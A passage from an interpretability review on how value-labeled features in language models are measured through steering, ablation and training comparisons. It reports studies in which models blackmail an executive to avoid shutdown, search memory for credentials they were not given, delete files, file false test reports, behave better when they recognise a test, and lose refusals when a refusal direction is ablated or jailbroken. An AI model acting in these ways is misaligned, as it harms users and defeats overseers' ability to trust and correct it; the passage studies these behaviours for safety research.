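The direction's effects on behavior don't show whether it represents something about the model or about someone else, either. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, the model chose a button that would delete a user's photos 75% of the time, although the other button did nothing. Without steering, it never chose that button, even after conversations in which users had insulted it and the direction was active on its own. But when asked which button was better to press and which was worse,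 the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices are poor evidence that it prefers harm. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask their models the reverse question, so some of the choices in *BACH-V* could likewise reflect attention to the option that matches the value rather than a preference for it.

### Positions and speakers to keep apart

A language model of this kind reads from left to right, which puts a hard limit on what its activations can mean. Activity on the user's message can't register a lie in the reply, because the model hasn't written the reply yet. It may help cause the lie, but as a measurement of the model's conduct it is in the wrong place. The experiments on emotion and pain suggest treating at least five positions separately:

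| Where the feature is active | Whose value it may reflect | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One the developer assigns | The same conversation without the assignment |
| User's message | The user's, that of someone the user describes, or the model's assessment of the situation | The same request from users with different aims |
| Last token before the reply | That of whoever speaks next | The same conversation with the roles swapped |
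| Reply in the assistant's own voice | The assistant's, or the user's as the assistant serves it | Replies to one message that do and don't enact the value |
| Reply in a character's voice, or a quotation | The character's | The same words in the assistant's own voice |

The user's conduct and the model's also have to vary independently. Suppose users ask for help with an insurance claim, and half describe the damage truthfully while half admit that they are exaggerating it. In both groups, the model always says "I checked the policy", but logs show that it did so only some of the time. If a "deception" feature's activation on those words depends on whether the model checked, the feature is tracking the model's lie, whereas if it depends on whether the user is exaggerating, it is tracking the user's. Comparing only honest users who get honest replies with dishonest users who get dishonest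 ones couldn't show which lie the feature tracks.

Averaging a feature's activity over a whole conversation loses the distinction between the user's tokens and the model's. Suppose an "honesty" feature has an activity of 1.0 on a user's 400 tokens and 0.2 on a model's 100-token reply. The average is 0.84. If a second model had the same activity on the user's tokens and on its own, but wrote a 400-token reply, the average would be 0.60. The feature would look weaker in the second model only because its reply was longer.

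## Does changing a value-labeled feature change what the model does?

Researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does, even when they choose the position and the speaker carefully, and raising the feature can lead to a different conclusion from removing it. Raising a "sycophancy" feature might make a model flatter its users even if its ordinary flattery has other causes. The model might also keep flattering them after the feature is removed, even if the feature ordinarily contributes to the flattery.

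### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

A feature is sufficient for a behavior if raising its activation produces that behavior where the model would otherwise have behaved differently. It is necessary if the behavior disappears when researchers remove the feature. Mediation is how much of a prompt change's effect on the model's behavior passes through the feature.

For refusal, one direction passed both of the first two tests. According to *HARC* (2026), Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this "refusal direction" made models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions built from different kinds of refusal pointed different ways. Amplifying them still gave similar refusal rates,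 and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. Ablating one direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly. Many directions can therefore be sufficient for refusal, probably because they share a component that most refusals need.

To measure mediation, researchers need a prompt that changes the conduct. Suppose a coding model files more false test reports when the prompt mentions a deadline. Let $Y(p, f)$ be the rate of false reports under prompt $p$ when researchers hold the feature at the activity it has under prompt $f$, with 1 for the deadline prompt and 0 for the same prompt without a deadline. The share of the effect that passes through the feature is

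$$\text{share} = \frac{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}{Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)}$$

In an invented example, a model files false reports in 30% of runs when the prompt includes a deadline and in 10% when it doesn't. When the prompt includes the deadline but the feature is held at its no-deadline level, the rate is 22%. The share of the deadline's effect that passes through the feature is then (30 − 22) / (30 − 10), or 40%.

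Researchers can also reverse the swap by setting the feature to its deadline activity in a prompt with no deadline. If the rate rose only from 10% to 12%, the share would be 10%. The shares from the two swaps differ when the feature's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Here, a false report may bring little benefit when there is no deadline.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) made this kind of measurement on a simpler task. They gave four open models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model favored the correct verdict on each statement and added the two results. In each model, replacing the activity of one or two neurons with their activity on the other statement in the pair reduced this total by 52.7% to 56.6%. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 7.78 to 3.67.

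The researchers say these neurons account for more than half of the effect, but the formula above gives a share of only 26% to 28%. If the neurons determined the whole verdict, swapping their activity would reverse both answers and take the total from 7.78 to −7.78, a fall of 200%. A fall of 53% is therefore about a quarter of the maximum.

### Pushing a feature too far

Many steering experiments push a feature well beyond its ordinary activity. Templeton and colleagues, for example, clamped features to five times their highest observed level. In another invented example, suppose a later unit in the model triggers lying, and its activity is

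$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 6)$$

where $f$ is the activity of a "secrecy" feature. In ordinary text $f$ never exceeds 2, so $r$ is always zero and the feature has no effect on lying. At five times its maximum, $f$ is 10, $r$ is 4, and the model lies. Steering has found a route from secrecy to lying that the model never uses in ordinary text.

Ablation can push too far as well. Ahmad and colleagues place every intervention on one scale, which they call the dose:

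$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value researchers set, $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the two statements in a pair, and $\Delta$ is its activity on the other statement minus its activity on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activity with its value on the other statement. If a neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, which changes the activity twice as much as a dose of −1 would. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, which is usually inactive, but a neuron's activity or a reading along a probe's direction may rarely be near zero.

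The contributions of later components changed almost linearly with dose between +1 and −1, but leveled off beyond −1. The effect of a large dose therefore poorly predicts the effect of a small one.

The strength of steering can determine the direction of its effect. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers steered an "unsafe and risky code" feature in a session where the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Lowering the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and worked by ordinary means. Raising the feature also reduced the searching, but in this case the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common, while larger increases led mostly to refusals. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and a negative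 judgment of it. Researchers would therefore conclude that the feature prevents unsafe conduct if they tried only a high setting, or that it causes unsafe conduct if they only lowered it.

It makes sense to measure steering strength in units of a difference that occurs without steering. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described chatbot users as mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. They had the models play a trust game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner who may return some of it. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent less. The direction separating the two kinds of copies lined up with personas such as caregiver and altruist at one end and saboteur and spy at the other.

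Kumar and colleagues used steering to test whether this explains the difference in trust. When they steered along a combined persona direction by one or two times the natural gap between the copies, transfers changed by at most $0.09, whereas the two kinds of copies had differed by $1.77 in a related test without steering. Steering a direction for negative emotion by up to four times the gap changed transfers by at most $0.13, although stronger steering had larger effects. These results show that a feature can differ between two models in the way their behavior would suggest and still explain little of that behavior. Because each test changed only one direction in a few layers, several directions together could still cause the difference.

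### Neighbors in the dictionary

Steering a feature also affects other features, because the directions in a dictionary aren't all perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them shifts the reading along the other by $\alpha c$. For example, if $\alpha = 10$ and $c = 0.3$, the reading along the other direction rises by 3.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps explain why some features are easier to steer. They selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that passed a check similar to Arad and colleagues' output score. For each feature, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They also computed each feature's neighbor density, the average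 cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary.

Features in denser parts of the dictionary tended to need less steering strength. The strongest rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.546, in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and it accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. The correlation was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and disappeared in the deepest layer tested in the smaller Gemma. In Qwen3-8B, density didn't predict how much strength the steerable features needed. Refusals may also have been more common than measured, because the keyword test used to count them found only 57.5% of those that a separate judge identified.

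In the Gemma layer with the strongest correlation, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the selected features, which the researchers used as a refusal direction. This supports their explanation that steering a crowded feature also moves neighbors that promote refusal. If that explanation is right, part of the effect that researchers attribute to the steered feature's label comes from its neighbors. For example, raising an "honesty" feature might make a model admit an error partly because it also raises neighboring features for apology or bluntness.

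Khan and colleagues leave side effects to future work, so their study doesn't show that crowded features have more of them. Isolated features need stronger steering, which can also damage the model's output. A useful check would be to subtract the neighboring features' directions from the steering vector and measure how much of the effect on behavior remains. Researchers could also measure behavior that the label doesn't predict, such as whether steering "honesty" makes the model refuse harmless requests.

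Passing a steering vector through an SAE and reading off the active features can fail to reveal the vector's side effects. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. The feature activations were nearly the same as for a vector of zeros. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros. Steering vectors have much smaller norms than ordinary activations, so the encoder's fixed thresholds largely determined which features turned on.

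Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. A vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another lacks the components common to both, but the SAE is designed for inputs that include them. The vector also has to lower some features and raise others, but an SAE's feature activations can't be negative. Of the features active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the examples without corrigible behavior. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each set of activations and then subtracting the results.

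### Conduct without the vocabulary

When steering has an effect, researchers still need to check whether it changed the model's behavior or only its choice of words. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, steering with a "sycophancy" vector made a model flatter the user, and steering with a "hallucination" vector made it invent information. These are the behaviors the labels name. Steering with an "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, which could come from a feature that only makes the model raise the subject.

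A sycophancy vector may control only the kind of sycophancy used to build it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports separate steering vectors for agreeing with users' factual errors and with their opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59%, but the factual vector changed it by only 19%. The label "sycophancy" can therefore cover a single causal direction in one model and two partly separate ones in another.

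Emotion vectors offer a clearer test of conduct, because an emotion word doesn't name any particular act. Anthropic built some for Claude Mythos Preview using the method that Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. They cut each session off just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

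Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them rarer. The researchers counted destructive commands, which the model can issue without using a calm or anxious word, so a change in vocabulary alone couldn't have produced this result.

The label "peaceful" gives little hint that steering with the feature makes a model more likely to delete other people's files. Anthropic's explanation is that the positive vectors made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, while the negative vectors made it more likely. Deliberation usually led the model to consider the risks. Steering did change how often the model deliberated, which supports this account, but researchers would need to hold deliberation fixed to measure how much of the effect passes through it,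 for example by comparing only runs in which the model stops to think.

Measurements taken without steering are consistent with the steering results. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, in the steps before a destructive command than in the steps before a comparable pause for thought. Since the vectors vary in the relevant direction during ordinary work, the steering effect is less likely to exist only at unnatural strengths.

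### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They then examined harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

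Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same request resembled harmless requests that the model accepted. The harmfulness direction comes from the first position and the refusal direction from the second.

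Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so testing only for refusal couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

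The answer "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a direction that only promoted refusal would be unlikely to produce an agreeable word. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is a typical refusal word. A direction that promotes such words would keep the answer at "No" even if it had changed the judgment. Under a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" to the question counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the direction mostly promotes refusal words, and that its effect may be shallower than a decision not to help. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would reduce the ambiguity.

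Some jailbreaks appear to work by weakening the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector based on the harmfulness signal can then catch harmful requests that the model accepts. For jailbreaks that used persuasion on Qwen2, such a detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for unsafe content.

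The harmfulness direction can therefore cause refusal when researchers steer the model along it, but it can also be active when the model complies. A value-labeled feature may work the same way. A feature that detects dishonesty could help a model avoid being dishonest in some circumstances and have no effect in others, depending on whether later parts of the model use its signal.

### Removing the recognition of a test

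Removing a feature can reveal behavior that the feature was suppressing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blackmail scenario like the one Goel and colleagues used, in which the assistant discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized the test.

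They chose 28 tokens associated with tests and artificial situations, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and removed the corresponding J-lens directions at every token in a range of layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Stated that the scenario was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Test-awareness directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

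The drop from 71% to 3% mostly confirms that the intervention worked, since removing the J-lens directions for these words should make the model less likely to write them. The blackmail figures show that the model's behavior changed too. In runs that ended in blackmail, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded that it had no alternative.

Even so, the model declined to blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs after the removal, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. Recognizing the test therefore contributed to good conduct but wasn't necessary for it in most runs. Recognition also seems to have contributed when the model didn't mention it. In about 52 of the unaltered runs, the model didn't say that it was in a test, and it didn't blackmail in any of them. If only saying so prevented blackmail, we would expect about four cases among those 52 runs, given the rate of 13 in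 180 after the removal. Either unspoken recognition also restrained the model, or the removal disrupted something else that restrained it.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing or suppressing an equal number of unrelated directions. Anthropic used a similar control when it suppressed three directions related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The random directions came from sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the evaluation-awareness directions made the model more willing to help with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Suppressing the random directions had smaller or no significant effects.

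Neither experiment measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. A model that no longer represents a scenario as artificial doesn't necessarily have good reason to believe it is real. The results do show that a feature can affect behavior its label doesn't mention, since neither "fictional" nor "benchmark" refers to blackmail. Removal can also show what supports good behavior. In the same study, it largely undid the benefits of a training method that had implanted ethical concepts.

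### The features that change most

A dictionary may contain millions of features, too many to steer one by one, so researchers often compare a model before and after training and steer only the features whose activity changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that this can miss the features that drive the behavior being studied, because a feature whose activity changed a lot may not have a large effect on that behavior.

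They use attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. For a feature with direction $d_i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the estimate is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at that token and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, so the second factor measures how far the activation is above its average along $d_i$. The vector $g_t$ measures how sensitive the reply's loss is to small changes in the activation, and a lower loss means the reply is more likely. The product $-(g_t \cdot d_i)$ is therefore positive if moving along the feature's direction makes the reply more likely. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and the reply is sensitive to it.

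In an invented example, one feature is 4 units above its average activity, and each unit adds 0.05 to the log-probability of a dishonest reply, so its attribution is 0.2. A second feature is only 0.5 units above its average, but each unit adds 2, so its attribution is 1.0. The second feature ranks lower by activity but higher by attribution.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of ranking features in a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. The first ranked features by the difference in attribution between aligned and misaligned replies to the same prompt, using 35 pairs of replies. The second ranked them by the difference in activity between this model and an aligned one. They steered with each of the top 100 features from each ranking and had GPT-5 grade the replies. The attribution ranking had more features that could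 increase or reduce misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. A second test, with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, gave the same result.

The same feature ranked first on the attribution list in both tests. Raising it in an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% in the first test and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other feature on either list. GPT-5 described it as a feature for long political arguments and emotional public commentary based on the texts that activate it, but called it provocative and incendiary based on the replies it produces. A search for features labeled "sycophancy" or "harm" could easily miss it.

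The activity ranking still found some features that affected behavior. The researchers expect it to do worse after broader training, when a model learns many things at once and most changes in activity are unrelated to the behavior in question. Alignment training is usually broad.

Attribution is an approximation that assumes the feature's effect stays roughly proportional to its activity, so it can fail where the model's response has leveled off. The researchers therefore confirmed their rankings by steering. They also recommend using replies the model itself wrote, since the purpose is to explain what caused them.

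### Backup pathways

Removing a feature may leave a model's behavior unchanged even if the feature matters, because another part of the model may make up for the loss. The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, where certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) help the model pick the right name to complete a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing these heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. A set of backup heads roughly tripled its contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, so the small drop understates how much the original heads normally contribute.

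Some increases after an ablation are not caused by a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes many neurons shifting slightly in both directions, so that much of the change cancels out. Researchers who pick out only the neurons with the largest increases can overestimate how much repair took place.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation comes from mechanisms that are already active before ablation. They looked for neurons and other directions in later layers that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the main truth neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably to changes in them. As the main signal weakened, 16 of these shifted away from the correct verdict, while the other 52, which the researchers call counterweights, shifted toward it. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B opposed the correct verdict when the model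 ran normally, but supported it once the researchers had reversed the main signal strongly enough. Because these changes were gradual, the researchers conclude that counterweights always act against the main signal, and that ablation merely removes what they were acting against. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also contributed more as researchers removed more of the original heads, which fits this account better than a switch that turns on after a failure.

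The distinction affects which experiments can find a hidden cause. Suppose a feature with activity $f$ adds $af$ to the model's tendency to lie, while a counterweight takes away $bf$. The net effect is

$$(a - b)f$$

If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, removing or raising the feature hardly changes the lying. Attribution would also give the feature a low score, because it estimates the net effect through all the later layers. If a backup acts only when the feature is missing, ablating the feature would not reveal its effect, but raising it could still increase lying.

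To test whether later components are masking a feature's effect, researchers can hold those components at their original activity while removing the feature. If the model then lies less, the feature was contributing to the lying and something downstream had been compensating for its removal. Researchers can also remove the feature and its suspected backup together, provided they also remove each one alone and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size. Both tests would suit the single "deception" features that failed to stop a model from lying in a game, because that result doesn't distinguish irrelevant features from those with effective backups.

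## How is a feature compared before and after alignment training?

Steering and ablation can show what a feature does in one model. A claim such as "the honesty feature fell by a third" compares measurements from the model before and after alignment training. The size of the change, and sometimes its sign, depends on which dictionary the researchers use, what text they run through the models, which tokens they average over, and whether they measure how often the feature fires or how strongly.

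### One dictionary or two

If a separate SAE is trained on the model before and after alignment training, the two SAEs can differ even when the models don't. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that identically trained SAEs learn different features. If an "honesty" feature appears in the first SAE but not the second, the model may have lost the concept, or the second SAE may have divided up the activations differently.

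Many studies therefore train one dictionary, usually on the earlier model, and apply it unchanged to both. The vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ are then the same for both models, so any change in $f_i$ must come from the activations. However, a fixed dictionary has no entry for a direction that training creates. Researchers can still check how well the dictionary fits the later model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs trained on six base models to their chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variation by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar check on snapshots of the model saved at different points in training.

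A third option is a crosscoder, a joint dictionary trained on both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version that rebuilds the two activations as

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

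Each feature has one activity $f_j$, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is near zero and that of $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ isn't, chat training seems to have created the feature.

Many of these features only appear to be new. The original crosscoder penalizes long directions, which can shrink a concept's direction to zero for the model where the concept is weaker. In an invented example, a concept contributes $c = 2$ to the chat model's activation and $c = 0.4$ to the base model's, and the penalty is 1 per unit of rebuilt length $y$. Training minimizes $(c - y)^2 + y$, which is smallest at $y = c - 0.5$. This gives a length of 1.5 for the chat model. For the base model it gives −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so $y$ is set to zero and the concept looks exclusive to the chat model.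 A concept can also look new because the crosscoder rebuilds it from other features for the base model.

Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had one of these problems. A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalize length, largely fixed them. But even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places, so it is a poor tool for measuring whether "honesty" has become more or less active. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

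Two other methods are meant to find features that fine-tuning introduces. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an SAE trained on the tuned model's activations minus the base model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes retraining a base dictionary in stages, first on the base model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then on the tuned model's activations on the base data, and finally on the tuned model's activations on the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only at the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning, since neither the new text nor the new weights alone produced them.

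### The same text or each model's own

If the models from before and after alignment training read the same passages, any difference in a feature's activity comes from their weights. But fixed text may miss a change in how the feature behaves when a model is acting, such as when it admits its own error rather than reading someone else's admission. On-policy text, which each model writes itself, includes such cases. However, the two models may write about different subjects, which can also affect the feature's activity.

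Changing only the prompt can change many of the same features as training does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions and used a fixed dictionary to list the 100 features that changed most. They then put worked solutions in the original model's prompt instead. Of the 100 features that changed most this time, 57 were on the first list.

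Anthropic faced this ambiguity when it compared an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. On several tests for misaligned behavior, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. The final model often wrote that it was being tested, so the features could have been responding to its own remarks. On one set of tests, however, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots. The "fake or suspicious content" feature still rose more than any other, and the model's replies can't explain that increase.

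In a thorough comparison, researchers run both models over both sets of replies, which gives four averages. They can then find the effect of the weights by comparing the two models on the same replies, and the effect of the text by comparing the two sets of replies within one model.

### Which tokens to include

Chat models read and write many tokens that only mark the structure of a conversation, such as those that open and close each turn. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their improved crosscoder fired mainly on these template tokens. Anthropic ranked features by how much they rose on ordinary chat questions, and nearly all of the top ten concerned the format of the conversation.

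While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic noticed a large early rise in the average activation of a feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful". The feature fired on tool-call tags, other formatting tokens, apparently random pieces of images, and parts of the sentence in which the model introduces itself as Claude. Its average could therefore rise just because the model called more tools, but someone who saw only the promoted words and the rise might report that training had made the model more loyal.

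Leaving out template tokens avoids this mistake but may also discard something important. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and restored the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's usual ones as those produced by adding the most chat-specific half of the features they compared. Reporting template tokens separately is safer.

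Averaging over a long reply can also hide a change. The base and chat models' predictions differed more than three times as much over the first few tokens of a reply as over the whole reply. A feature that mainly affects how a reply begins could change a lot in those tokens but barely affect the overall average.

### How often and how strongly

A feature's mean activity is the share of tokens on which it fires multiplied by its average strength when it fires. If an "honesty" feature fires on 10% of tokens with an average strength of 2 before alignment training, and on 4% with an average strength of 5 afterward, the mean is 0.2 both times. A researcher who looked only at the mean would report no change, although the feature now fires less often and much more strongly.

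Counting how often a feature fires has the opposite weakness. If the feature was just below its threshold on many tokens, a tiny change in the activations may push it over, and the count will jump. Reporting both numbers takes little extra work, since they come from the same readings.

### Separating changed contexts from changed responses

Suppose researchers sort each model's replies into kinds of context, such as talk about honesty and occasions to admit an error. If $p_k$ is the share of replies of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the feature's average activity in them, the overall mean is

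$$\bar f = \sum_k p_k\, a_k$$

With primes for the values after training, the change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar f' - \bar f = \underbrace{\sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,\frac{a_k + a'_k}{2}}_{\text{changed contexts}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p_k + p'_k}{2}\,(a'_k - a_k)}_{\text{changed response}}$$

In an invented example, training makes a model talk about honesty less but makes the feature respond more strongly when the model has an error to admit:

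| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Activity | From changed contexts | From changed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about honesty | 10% → 4% | 5 → 5 | −0.300 | 0 |
| Occasions to admit an error | 5% → 5% | 2 → 3 | 0 | +0.050 |
| Everything else | 85% → 91% | 0.1 → 0.1 | +0.006 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.685 → 0.441 | −0.294 | +0.050 |

The mean falls by about 36% entirely because the model talks less about honesty, even though the response where honesty is at stake has risen by half.

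Using fixed text would have given the opposite result. If both models read the original model's replies, and the feature responds to a given kind of reply the same way whichever model wrote it, the mean rises by about 7%, from 0.685 to 0.735. Two teams could therefore study the same pair of models with the same dictionary, and one would report a fall in "honesty" while the other reported a rise.

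The split depends on how finely the researchers sort the replies. Suppose the feature's activity is 4 whenever the model admits an error and 0 whenever it hides one. The rise from 2 to 3 would then mean the model now admits 75% of its errors instead of 50%, with no change in how the feature responds to an admission. If the researchers sorted admissions and concealments separately, the +0.050 would move from the response column to the contexts column. They therefore need to sort replies by the model's conduct as well as by subject, which requires an independent record of what the model did.

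### When a label stops fitting

The calculation treats the feature as the same in both models, but a label written for the original model may no longer describe it accurately after training.

Galichin and colleagues use the term feature drift for changes in when an existing feature fires. They ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. Each SAE kept 100 features active per token, and between about 18 and 67 of these were the same in both models (a Jaccard index of 0.1 to 0.5). The dictionary still captured much of the difference in the chat model's activations, so the chat model seemed to be using existing features in new places.

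They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In each version of the model, they listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five were on both lists. They built a direction from each list and tested both on the chat model:

| Features used to build the direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
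|---|---|---|
| The 64 from the chat model | About 10% | About 50% |
| The 64 from the base model | About 70% | Under 5% |

Without the removal, all the replies to harmful requests were safe. Training had therefore made the model's refusals depend on features most of which hadn't been among the most specific to harmful requests before training. A label based on the base model's text probably wouldn't mention refusal. Base models have no chat template, so Galichin and colleagues had to read the base model at a line break and the chat model at the end of its template. This difference in format may account for some of the difference between the lists.

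To check whether a feature's old label still fits, researchers can first run the trained model on new text, including its own replies, and have someone relabel the feature without seeing the old label. If the label names a value, such as honesty, the new examples should include text that mentions honesty without enacting it, text that enacts it without mentioning it, text that does both, and text that does neither. This matters because a feature could shift between responding to mentions of honesty and responding to honest behavior while still appearing to concern honesty.

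The second check is to repeat the intervention in both models. Suppose that before training, the "honesty" feature has a typical activity of 2, and each unit of activity raises the rate of admitted errors by 4 percentage points, for a contribution of 8 points. If after training the typical activity is 3 but each unit adds only 1 point, the contribution falls to 3 points, so the feature affects the behavior less even though it is more active.

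Anthropic suppressed directions related to recognizing tests in both the final Claude Sonnet 4.5 model and an earlier snapshot. Misaligned actions increased in both, but more in the earlier snapshot. Anthropic infers that the final model behaved better partly because it recognized tests and partly for other reasons. Testing only the earlier snapshot would have led researchers to overestimate how much the final model's good behavior depended on recognizing tests.

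Consistent activity is a poor substitute for this test. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied translation features in Gemma models. Of the 22 features that passed a strict test for discovery, only one had robust effects when the researchers intervened across many languages.

### Fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

Several 2026 studies have used fixed dictionaries to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and compared them with the original on the same text. The table gives cosine similarities for the raw activations and for the lists of SAE feature activities:

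| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples only) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations barely move, while the features change a good deal. Chopra concludes that the apparent stability hides a real shift in meaning.

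Both can be true. Suppose every activation has a part of length 10 that never varies and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the text. If training replaced the second part with an unrelated one of the same length, the cosine similarity would still be $100/104 \approx 0.96$. An SAE subtracts a fixed offset before it computes the features, which can remove much of the constant part, so the change is easier to see in the features than in the raw cosine. The features can also exaggerate the change, because these SAEs set any feature below its threshold to zero, and small movements can switch features on or off.

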